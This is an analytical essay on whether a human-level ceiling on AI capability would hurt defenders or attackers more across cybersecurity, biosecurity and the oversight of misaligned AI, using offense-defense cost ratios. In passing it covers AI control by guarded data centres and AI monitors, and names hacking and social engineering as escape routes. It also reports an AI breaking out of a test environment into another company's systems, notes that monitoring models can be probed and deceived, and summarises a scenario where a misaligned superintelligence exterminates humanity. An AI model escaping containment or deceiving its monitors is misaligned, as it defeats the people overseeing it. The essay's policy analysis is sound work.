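# Offense and Defense Under a Human-Level Ceiling on AI

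## What a capability ceiling would forbid and how the offense-defense balance is measured

A capability ceiling is an agreed or enforced limit on how capable AI systems may become. Some AI safety proposals would hold the ceiling at roughly human level, where AI is about as good as top human experts at most intellectual work, while researchers learn to make stronger systems safe. These proposals are mainly meant to guard against misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. But people also want AI to find flaws in software before criminals do, detect disease outbreaks early, and catch other AI systems misbehaving. The ceiling would limit these protective systems too, which raises the question of whether attackers or defenders would lose more from it.

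A human-level ceiling would deny both attackers and defenders any AI system that could do what no human expert, or team of experts, could do. Whether these losses cancel out depends on what exactly the ceiling restricts, which people often leave vague, and on what it means for attack or defense to have the advantage.

### The ceiling in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes a ceiling of this kind year by year. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo that earlier wrote *AI 2027*. The group recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Larsen described the aim as taking perhaps a decade over a development that might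 otherwise take a single year.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in those data centers under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, puts this near-total pause in cognitive ability at around 2035. AI then stays at that level for about five years while the AIs themselves work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns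 with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. The same page gives the authors' estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it will happen.

The ceiling is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, a level the AI Futures Project had already defined in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress. A TED-AI must match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It must also be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States if placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

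Because it includes the words "or beat", the definition of TED-AI sets a minimum level of ability, but a treaty would have to set a maximum. The next general milestone in the model is artificial superintelligence. The group measures ability in standard deviations above the median professional, and it requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and that median. If the best person in some field is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be at 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. A system at 6 could do things in that field that no person can do, and it would satisfy the definition of TED-AI but fall far short of superintelligence. A ceiling "at TED-AI" presumably excludes most of the range between 4 and 12, but inspectors would need a specific limit within that range.

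A ceiling also differs from a measure that only slows AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that such a rule, applied generously, would delay TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. This delay would change when attackers and defenders get stronger AI, whereas a ceiling would keep it from both for years, long enough for the difference between their needs to become apparent.

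### Quality, speed, copies and breadth

A limit at human level could restrict at least four different quantities, and Plan A restricts some of them much more than others.

The ceiling stops growth in the quality of thought, meaning how hard a problem the system can solve given enough time. A TED-AI can find the flaw that the best security researcher would find, or design the vaccine that the best immunologist would design, but it can't reliably solve problems that no such expert could solve.

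A human-level ceiling permits AIs that think much faster than people, even though no one would call a human who thought that fast human-level. Kokotajlo describes AIs that think at 100 times human speed. At that rate, an expert-level system could do a working year's thinking, about 2,000 hours, in 20 hours. But Kokotajlo also points out that people still hold social change to something closer to their own pace, even when their AI advisers think much faster. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait when a protective step depends on a person's approval or on cells growing in a dish.

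The test for TED-AI sets a minimum for the number of copies, in the clause about a tenth of jobs on half the computing power, but no maximum. Astral Codex Ten describes millions to billions of AIs at the level of top human geniuses, and 80,000 Hours describes a population of AIs that doubles once or twice a year. Over a five-year pause, that population would grow between 32-fold (five doublings) and about 1,000-fold (ten), with no change in the quality of any single system. Plan A caps the hardware, but loosely. As quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries in the agreement limit their total production of robots and computing power to fourfold growth a year, and the United States has a cap in 2032 equivalent to 5 billion H100s (an Nvidia chip that was a standard for AI work in the early 2020s).

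Falling computing costs also mean that everybody can afford more AI attackers and defenders, even if nobody is allowed more capable ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a million-dollar job would cost about a thousand dollars after five years. Most of the drop comes from better algorithms, which a pause might well slow, but hardware gains alone, at about 1.5 times a year, would still cut the cost by a factor of seven or eight over the same five years.

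The remaining quantity is breadth. A top virologist is usually not an expert in network security, but TED-AI has expert ability in virtually every field at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out, about a similar definition, that no individual human has that kind of intelligence, only a large collection of experts. Genewein and colleagues say that a system no better than expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence. An attack that once needed several specialists who trusted one another may now need only one person with access to one system. For defense, a small hospital or a poor country can use skills it could never have hired.

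Taken together, the four mean that a ceiling on quality alone leaves the world with millions of fast, tireless, broadly expert defenders. It also leaves attackers of the same kind, since in Alexander's account the resulting AIs are available to everyone. This is parity, the condition in which attackers and defenders use AI of equal capability. Their numbers can still differ, because a bank or a health ministry can usually pay for more copies than a criminal gang can.

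A ceiling that holds for each AI system might not hold for a large group of them that coordinates well. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. But they list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, and they think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence once collectives and organizations are counted. A billion TED-AIs running at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 billion people.

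It is far from certain that the copies could coordinate, though, and some problems can't be divided among them. A million copies can each read a different stretch of code, so a search for known kinds of error can go about as fast as one can pay for. But when a problem depends on a single step that no expert would see, adding more experts of the same quality may not help. The defensive tools that a ceiling permanently rules out are those that depend on such steps. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how many such steps there are and whether attackers depend on them more than defenders do.

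### A ceiling over an uneven surface

AI capabilities advance unevenly, although the discussion so far has treated them as rising together toward expert level. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Their examples from 2026 include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In a third example, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine, and drafted fixes for them. Lifland, writing on 1 December 2026, still treats TED-AI as something in the future. Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different capabilities.

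A human-level ceiling could apply to such a system's overall ability, as the test of 95 percent of remote jobs suggests. But the skills that develop last determine when a system passes such a test. By the time its weakest skills reach expert level, its strongest may be far above it, so a world that had formally paused at "top human expert" might contain AI far better than any human at finding flaws. On this reading, the ceiling forbids much less than its name implies, which weakens the arguments about both lost defensive tools and lost weapons.

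The limit could instead apply to each task separately. It would then outlaw systems that people already use and few fear, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is built for one kind of task, and Genewein and colleagues do not count such narrow systems as superintelligence. A task-by-task ceiling would also require companies to withdraw or deliberately weaken models that find software flaws better than people do, while many of those flaws remain unfixed.

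A ceiling on selected abilities lies between these, and the safety argument in Plan A suggests one. Alexander explains that the plan relies on control rather than on the AIs of the 2030s being fully aligned. The AIs would run in guarded data centers that they could not leave even if they tried, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch what they do. Hacking and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access, threaten this arrangement, so the operators are supposed to make sure that no AI is good enough at either to get out. Hacking is already one of AI's stronger abilities. Kokotajlo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI, which was well below TED-AI, used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An inspector who cared about escape would have to base the limit for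 hacking on what the safeguards can withstand, and the skill of the best human hacker would be only a rough guide to that.

Another option is to cap an input instead of measuring ability. Lifland defends limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, against Amodei's preference for blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but capping it limits ability only indirectly and doesn't guarantee which skills will end up above or below human level.

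### The balance as a ratio of costs

Working out who loses more requires a measure of advantage, and the usual one comes from security studies. The political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 paper, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined how the steps one state takes for its own safety can make its neighbors less safe. How bad this gets depends partly on whether defending is cheaper than attacking. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces it could attack with. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

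Critics complained that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann answered both complaints in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favors the defender. Outside land warfare, "take territory" becomes whatever the attacker is after, such as entry to a network.

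Suppose a hospital group spends $2 million a year on computer security, and an intruder would need $6 million to get through it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3, or in Jervis's terms, the hospitals spend about 33 cents to offset each dollar of attack. If both sides then get human-level AI, the hospitals might keep up a reasonable defense for $500,000, while an intruder could beat it for $600,000. The ratio falls to 1.2. The hospitals are worse off although defense has become four times cheaper, because attack has become ten times cheaper.

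A ceiling holds the ratio at 1.2, and judging its effect requires comparing that figure with the ratio superhuman AI would have produced. If superhuman AI would have cut the cost of defense to $50,000 and the cost of attack only to $300,000, the ratio would have been 6, and the ceiling has left the hospitals much worse off. If it would have cut defense to $250,000 and attack to $60,000, the ratio would have been 0.24, and the ceiling has spared the hospitals from having to spend over four dollars for every dollar of attack. Nobody has observed the superhuman figures, so every answer to the opening question relies on an argument about what they would be.

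The ratio also leaves something out. If AI made attack and defense both ten times cheaper, the ratio in the example would stay at 3, but an attack would cost $600,000 where it used to cost $6 million, and many more groups can raise the smaller sum. An unchanged balance is compatible with a good deal more harm. Nor need the ratio stay put as budgets grow, a possibility that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

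A more basic objection is that there is no single balance to measure. The hospital group faces a different ratio against a gang that sends its staff fraudulent emails than against a foreign intelligence service that exploits a previously unknown flaw in the hospitals' scanners. Both ratios would change again if the target were a bank. Averaging them produces a number that describes no actual contest, and it would hide how unequal the stakes are, since one engineered pandemic could do more damage than any number of stolen passwords. Kokotajlo's ranking of dangers is uneven in the same way, with misuse by weak actors looking mostly manageable except for bioweapons, where offense may beat defense.

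Careful applications of the theory support the objection. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann (cost, territorial goals, optimality and the way forces are employed) to the use of drones in the defense of Taiwan. They find that drones can help the defender by raising the attacker's losses and complicating its supply. But this advantage depends on, among other things, cheap procurement, production that can survive disruption and a military willing to change its doctrine. If the answer for one island, one likely attacker and one class of weapon has that many conditions, a flat statement that "AI favors the attacker" has very little content. The ratio is still useful when the attacker, target and means are specified, but it has to be worked out again for each combination, and a ceiling could help defenders in some and hurt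 them in others.

Most of the argument about a ceiling concerns three fields of defense. In cyber defense, people and AI systems look for flaws in software and try to fix them before an intruder can use them. Biological defense covers detecting outbreaks, protecting people from infection, and developing vaccines and treatments. The third field is detecting misaligned AI, where the attacker is itself an AI system. Parity under a ceiling then means that the overseer is no more capable than the system it has to judge.

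## The view that a ceiling favors attackers

A critic of the ceiling can argue that it would cost defenders more than attackers. At full strength, the argument has five premises:

1. Human-level AI is already enough for catastrophic attacks, so a ceiling at that level does not disarm attackers.
2. Defenders must cover every target while an attacker needs only one opening, so defenders gain more from capability above human level.
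3. Defenders will obey the ceiling and some attackers will not.
4. Defenders get a head start by using new models first, and a frozen frontier ends it.
5. Safe superintelligence would lower other catastrophic risks, and a ceiling postpones it.

If all five premises hold, a ceiling probably leaves the world more exposed than continued progress would. But the premises come from different people, most of whom were not discussing a human-level ceiling. Several took part in the dispute over "pacing the frontier", named after an essay that Amodei published in September 2026. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. An objection to such a short delay may not apply to a ceiling.

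Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops faster, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants AI developed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He rejects the idea that safety requires a slowdown, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, reports that Huang called AI "completely in our control" while promoting open-source models on a European tour. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere but points out that a slowdown would also ease business problems that rapid progress has created for the leading labs. Huang's claim is about whether people can control AI, but the argument against a ceiling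 depends on who gains more from it.

### Human-level AI is dangerous enough

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The letter addressed present risks, not a ceiling. But no model had reached TED-AI at the time, so a ceiling at that level would still allow the models that posed those risks.

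The evidence from computer security is similar. In *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”*, Bianco (2026) says that practically every recent model can already find an uncomfortable number of flaws in old software. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

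Scott Alexander, who supports a human-level ceiling, grants the premise for that ceiling specifically. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, someone could turn the technology that cures cancer into bioweapons or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). To address this, the plan would confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

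The premise may be true, but it shows only that a ceiling leaves considerable danger in place. It doesn't show that a ceiling adds danger, so it doesn't count against one. Defenders also may not need superhuman tools against human-level attackers. For example, if an intruder gets in with a reused password, the defender can fix this by changing the password and requiring a second proof of identity.

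I would expect this reply to be weaker in biology, where a cure can be much harder to make than a weapon.

Immunologists spent decades looking for a vaccine against HIV, which evolved naturally. If a competent virologist with AI help could make a pathogen that is as hard to vaccinate against, attackers would have an advantage over equally skilled defenders, who would have to rely on protections other than vaccines.

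### One opening against many targets

Attackers have historically had "significant structural advantages in cyberspace", according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. A company has to secure every server, account and supplier, because an intruder can look for any it missed.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can try 1,000 hospitals, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being breached. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, defenders would have to cut each hospital's chance to about 0.001 percent, a hundredfold improvement. If defenders must be nearly perfect, they may need superhuman AI. The most promising route to near-perfect defense is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. One proof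 covers every possible input, so defenders no longer have to search for vulnerabilities one by one.

Several assessments agree that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. The US National Academies expect this in the near term because finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people are easy to compress into fewer, faster steps, while much defensive work involves coordination between teams. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) reached the same conclusion from benchmarks, a literature review, tests of AI agents and a survey of experts, most of whom expected the attackers' advantage to narrow but persist. None of this work concerns a ceiling, and it supports only the first half of the premise, since an advantage for attackers today doesn't show that capability above human level would remove it.

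The reasons for attackers' current advantage suggest that AI at or below human level could remedy much of it. The agents tested in *Frontier AI's Impact* struggled with flexible planning and specialized tools, both of which matter especially for defense. Human experts can handle both, so a ceiling at expert level would allow AI that can too. Human experts also already do formal verification, slowly and at great expense, and a ceiling on quality would still permit a very large number of AI verifiers.

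Other obstacles have little to do with capability. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Martin's report that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defenders often get none. Defenders also have to act on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. A more capable model might better predict which patch will break something, but someone would still have to approve the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts that some well-equipped companies may get formal verification of all their software, but describes many "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, understaff security and struggle to follow good practice. Bianco thinks a slowdown would barely affect cybersecurity,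 partly because many organizations still neglect basics such as keeping an inventory of their machines and limiting what each account can do.

An attacker also needs more than a single opening to succeed. An intruder with a stolen password still has to explore the network, gain wider permissions, find the valuable data and get it out. The defender needs to detect the intruder at only one of these steps. If defenders catch 70 percent of the remaining intruders at each of ten steps, about 0.0006 percent (0.3^10) get through. Across the 1,000 hospitals, the chance of even one success is then about 0.6 percent, although no single safeguard is close to perfect.

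This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If every hospital uses the same monitoring AI, an attacker who finds its blind spot may complete all ten steps undetected at all of them. A fast attacker might also finish before anyone responds to the alarm. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and perhaps test it, and could be detected at each step. After release, the pathogen spreads without any further steps by the attacker, so one undetected attempt may be enough.

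### Obedient defenders and disobedient attackers

In November 2026 Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted by Lifland. His company sells the models whose development a pause would stop. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would catch up, according to TechRadar. In the same article John Strand, who owns a security company and was also discussing a slowdown, argued that restrictions on individual companies or countries will be hard to maintain until the United States, China and the leading labs negotiate together.

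*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from a 2023 debate, makes the argument in more detail. It compares countries that would break an AI pause to tax havens. Governments share an interest in a minimum tax rate on capital, but a country that undercuts the others attracts their money, so havens persist. The reward for breaking an AI pause could be far larger. But the essay concerns an open-ended ban on advanced AI, under which the cost of training could keep falling until many actors could afford it.

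A ceiling does not require most attackers to obey it. A ransomware gang rents or downloads models that somebody else trained, so if no developer trains a superhuman model, the gang can't get one even if it ignores the law. The main cheating risk comes from those who can train such a model in secret, which for some years probably means states and large companies. Without a ceiling, the gang might get superhuman AI as well.

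Supporters of Plan A also argue, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones. This is more reassuring while the ceiling is still rising, because once the transparent projects stop, a covert project can pass them by continuing, however slowly. Alexander reports an estimate that hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But a cheater might do serious damage with a model only slightly better at hacking than the ceiling allows.

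Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that states would not necessarily have an incentive to cheat, as they would in an arms race. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the benefits of being first. Both countries can then keep to an agreement out of self-interest. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument fails for a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

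Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, gives a further reason to doubt that restraint means defeat. Writing for the research group Forethought, Parrack argues that having about nine times China's AI computing power is a more important advantage for the US than its research lead of a few months, and proposes slowing research while continuing to deploy AI. Under a ceiling, the extra computing power would let the US run more copies of its AI for defense, which should help against a rival at or near the ceiling but perhaps not against one far above it.

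### The end of the head start

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, comes closest to the fourth premise. Saxe wants companies to make their best cybersecurity models widely available, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse: "Let defenders use the best tools and give them an unfair advantage". Attackers tend to avoid models whose owners can watch and block them. They can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Saxe says these are only a few months behind the best models. Saxe is arguing against limits on access, but the argument also applies to a ceiling. If the best models stop improving and open-weight models keep improving until they catch up, defenders lose their advantage within months.

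The advantage may be brief even without a ceiling. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that by most assessments China either already has models with comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Saxe also favors releasing more American open-weight models, for fear of leaving that market to others. Such releases would tend to shorten the head start further.

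A frozen frontier also stops new kinds of attack from appearing, and these are the main reason a head start is valuable. Suppose a new model comes out every six months and reveals 1,000 more flaws in a hospital group's software. The group gets each model three months before attackers do and fixes 150 flaws a month. When attackers get the first model, 550 flaws are still open. By the time the second model comes out, the group has fixed 900 flaws and faces 1,000 more, so its backlog grows by 100 with every model. If the frontier freezes after the first model, the group gets no more head starts, but it fixes all 1,000 flaws in under seven months.

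This reply works only as long as the ceiling holds, because the flaws that only a stronger model could find remain in the software. New software will also bring new flaws, although Saxe points out that defenders can check their own code before they release it. In biology there may be no finite list of weaknesses to fix, because a whole population can be susceptible to a new pathogen even if the methods for making it are years old.

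Bianco suggests that models have improved faster than defenders' ability to use them, and recommends building better software around existing models over pursuing new ones. If that is right, a freeze would give defenders time to learn to make better use of the tools they already have.

### Other catastrophes during the wait

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life among the dangers that AI could help prevent. He argues that the risk from AI falls as alignment research proceeds, while these other risks grow, until at some point further delay does more harm than good. He puts that point decades rather than centuries away. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the same worry about a very long ban.

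Carlsmith makes the comparison more precise, for restraint on AI development in general. Each year of delay exposes civilization to another year of background risk, which safe superintelligence might have reduced. The delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than that year's background risk. How fast the risk from misaligned AI is falling therefore matters more than how large it is. Carlsmith describes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based only on the interests of people alive today, that even a 99 percent risk of death from superintelligence would not justify a long delay if the risk were hardly falling. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would usually not be worthwhile. Carlsmith, who gives future generations much more weight, thinks the first few years of a slowdown could easily reduce risk by more than they add.

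The best objection is that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a critic of the ceiling can't assume that the world would otherwise have its protection on schedule. Superintelligence could also create new dangers. Human-level AI, meanwhile, can reduce some of the background risk during the wait.

Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise considerably as AI spreads dangerous skills, possibly faster than defenses improve. That would make a long stay at human level dangerous, but Carlsmith treats it as a reason to pause earlier, before those skills spread. A critic who combines the premises should also avoid counting the same pandemic twice, both as an attack that human-level AI makes possible and as a background risk that superintelligence would have removed.

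### What evidence would bear on the premises

Whether human-level AI is enough for a catastrophe is an empirical question. Controlled trials can measure how much further people get with AI help on each step of an attack, including laboratory work. Written tests of knowledge may be poor predictors of how well people do that work.

Defenders have more to cover than attackers largely because of how attack and defense work. The premise that they also gain more from superhuman capability is empirical, and nobody can test it directly yet. But researchers can track the resources that attack and defense require as models improve, especially in tasks such as finding software flaws, where AI has already passed human experts. The premise would gain support if defense came to require fewer resources relative to attack after AI passed experts at a task, and lose some if flaws piled up because organizations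 didn't install fixes.

Researchers could also test how easy it is to cheat. Inspectors could run exercises in which one team hides chips and another looks for them, and developers could estimate how much computing power it takes to exceed a given ceiling in a single dangerous skill. To assess the defenders' head start, researchers could measure how long defenders have a new capability before attackers do, how much they fix in that time, and how often new models bring new methods of attack rather than more of the old ones.

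The claim about postponed benefits is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment. Evidence about the pace of alignment research and changes in biological or nuclear risk would make the forecast more precise. How much weight to give people not yet born is an ethical question, and different answers to it partly explain why Carlsmith would accept longer delays than the few years Bostrom would accept.

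## The view that human-level defense can keep pace if deployed widely and early

A supporter of the ceiling can turn much of the critic's case around and argue that a freeze would let defenders catch up. The argument has four premises:

1. The ceiling limits attackers too, so defenders face a fixed target.
2. Defenders have more money and computing power, legal access to the systems they protect, and better knowledge of them.
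3. Most losses happen because people haven't installed protections that already exist, which takes labor and will more than new inventions.
4. A ceiling gives people time to install them.

If all four premises hold, attacks should get harder the longer the ceiling lasts. But the premises come from people who were mostly not discussing a ceiling. Vitalik Buterin, whose version of the argument is the most developed, was writing about superintelligence.

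### Fixed attackers and better-placed defenders

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers how computer security might change at several levels of AI ability. At the "expert" level, which is close to the proposed ceiling, AI finds flaws and hides its tracks as well as the best humans. Lohn expects that if such AI became widely available, every organization could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies. Small organizations might become harder targets than large ones, because they have less for an attacker to probe.

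Attackers would have the same expertise, though. The common wisdom in the field is that the best attackers will breach any target if they have enough time, and Lohn infers from this that expert-level AI attackers would often beat expert-level AI defenders. Whether they kept winning would depend on how many undiscovered flaws remained. If defenders found and fixed most of them, even superhuman attackers might fail.

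The first premise therefore holds only if new attacks become scarce, and a limit on intelligence doesn't guarantee that. The best hackers of 2020 were presumably no cleverer than those of 1995, but they had 25 more years of accumulated tricks and better tools. Expert-level AIs could keep accumulating tricks in the same way, with more copies at work each year. New attacks would still appear under a ceiling, though probably more slowly than without one, and an expert defender could also have found any of them.

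A freeze could also make the defenders' AI a fixed target. Lohn points out that AI systems can be manipulated, and that an attacker could test a deception billions of times on a copy before using it. If a hospital group relied on the same monitoring model for five years, attackers would have that long to study it. The developer could retrain the model against known deceptions without making it more capable overall, if the rules of the ceiling allowed this.

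The second premise has firmer support. Lohn collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for an offensive one, and several of the defensive ones rest on the defender owning the system. The owner decides which machines connect to which, can record almost anything that happens on them, and can run a large AI model on powerful computers nearby. An intruder has to use the victim's machines or exchange data with a distant server, and either may raise an alarm. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder risks detection by scanning it on the spot or sending it elsewhere. Defenders can also warn one another about a new attack, whereas attackers who share a method may reveal it to defenders.

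The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). These programs feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, and for years they have found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but they still became core defensive tools, largely because defenders funded them and had deeper access to the systems being tested. Both sides had the same superhuman ability in one narrow skill, and defenders seem to have benefited.

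The owner's advantages don't apply everywhere. An attacker can search open-source code for flaws on a private machine, where no defender is watching. Some attackers also work hard enough to match the owner's knowledge of a network. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people got to know a network better than its designers did. Although defenders as a group have far more money than attackers, a school can't draw on a bank's security budget. Cheap expert-level AI would help the school more than anyone, but someone there would have to set it up and give it access to the school's systems.

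### Protections that already exist

Most of the support for the third premise comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), 31 percent of the incidents Verizon analyzed began with a software flaw and 13 percent with stolen login details. The US government lists flaws that attackers are known to use, and organizations should fix these first. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that organizations completely fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws detected on their systems. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the average time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organization faced about 50 percent more critical flaws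 than a year earlier.

Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in such break-ins more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025, which was before the strongest hacking models of 2026 existed. The figures also count incidents, whereas the premise is about losses, and one rare attack on a power grid could cause greater losses than thousands of ordinary break-ins.

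Speed is also a difficulty, because 71 percent of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). An organization that takes 43 days to fix each flaw may eventually fix them all, but it is still exposed for about five weeks after that first week each time. Clearing the backlog once, during a pause, therefore wouldn't be enough. Organizations would have to become permanently faster, and human-level AI could plausibly do much of the extra work.

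AI can supply labor for defense more easily than the motivation to use it. The National Academies describe incentives in cybersecurity as often misaligned with long-term resilience. A company that loses its customers' data bears only part of the cost, so it may spend less on protection than its customers would want. Cheaper labor makes protection less expensive, but a ceiling on AI doesn't change who bears the losses when a company fails to protect its data.

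The premise also fits software better than it fits biology or misaligned AI. In biology, some known protections, such as cleaner indoor air and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, are still not widely used, but nobody can stockpile a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. For misaligned AI, there may be no proven protection to deploy, and finding one is a main purpose of the ceiling.

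Time helps only if people add protections faster than they add things that need protecting. If a water company removed 100 weaknesses a year while its new AI projects introduced 120, it would end a five-year pause with 100 more weaknesses than it had at the start. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks. Lohn adds that recovery from an attack gets harder when AI-run systems have no manual controls, or when people forget how to use them.

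This is a real possibility under Plan A, which freezes the quality of AI but not its use. Rodriguez and Cox report that GDP growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33 in the scenario. An economy growing that fast would contain a great deal of new equipment and software, and somebody would have to secure all of it.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, had two endings. In the darker one, a misaligned superintelligence called Consensus-1 quietly infects most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and aging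 by 2029. Buterin asks what would happen if both sides got the new technology.

Buterin proposes combining several partial protections against biological attack: air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, sensors that detect unknown viruses, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He roughly estimates that together these could stop even measles from spreading. He concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of even partial failure.

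Buterin believes that the "endgame" of computer security, its long-run state, strongly favors defenders. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs. But if such tools are openly available, developers can run them on each new version of a program before releasing it, and attackers then search code that an equally good tool has already checked. Buterin expects some bugs to survive, because people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, and because companies will prefer more features to fewer bugs where safety isn't at stake. He thinks neither reason applies to the small amount of critical code that keeps people alive. Hardware would also need checks built into its manufacture.

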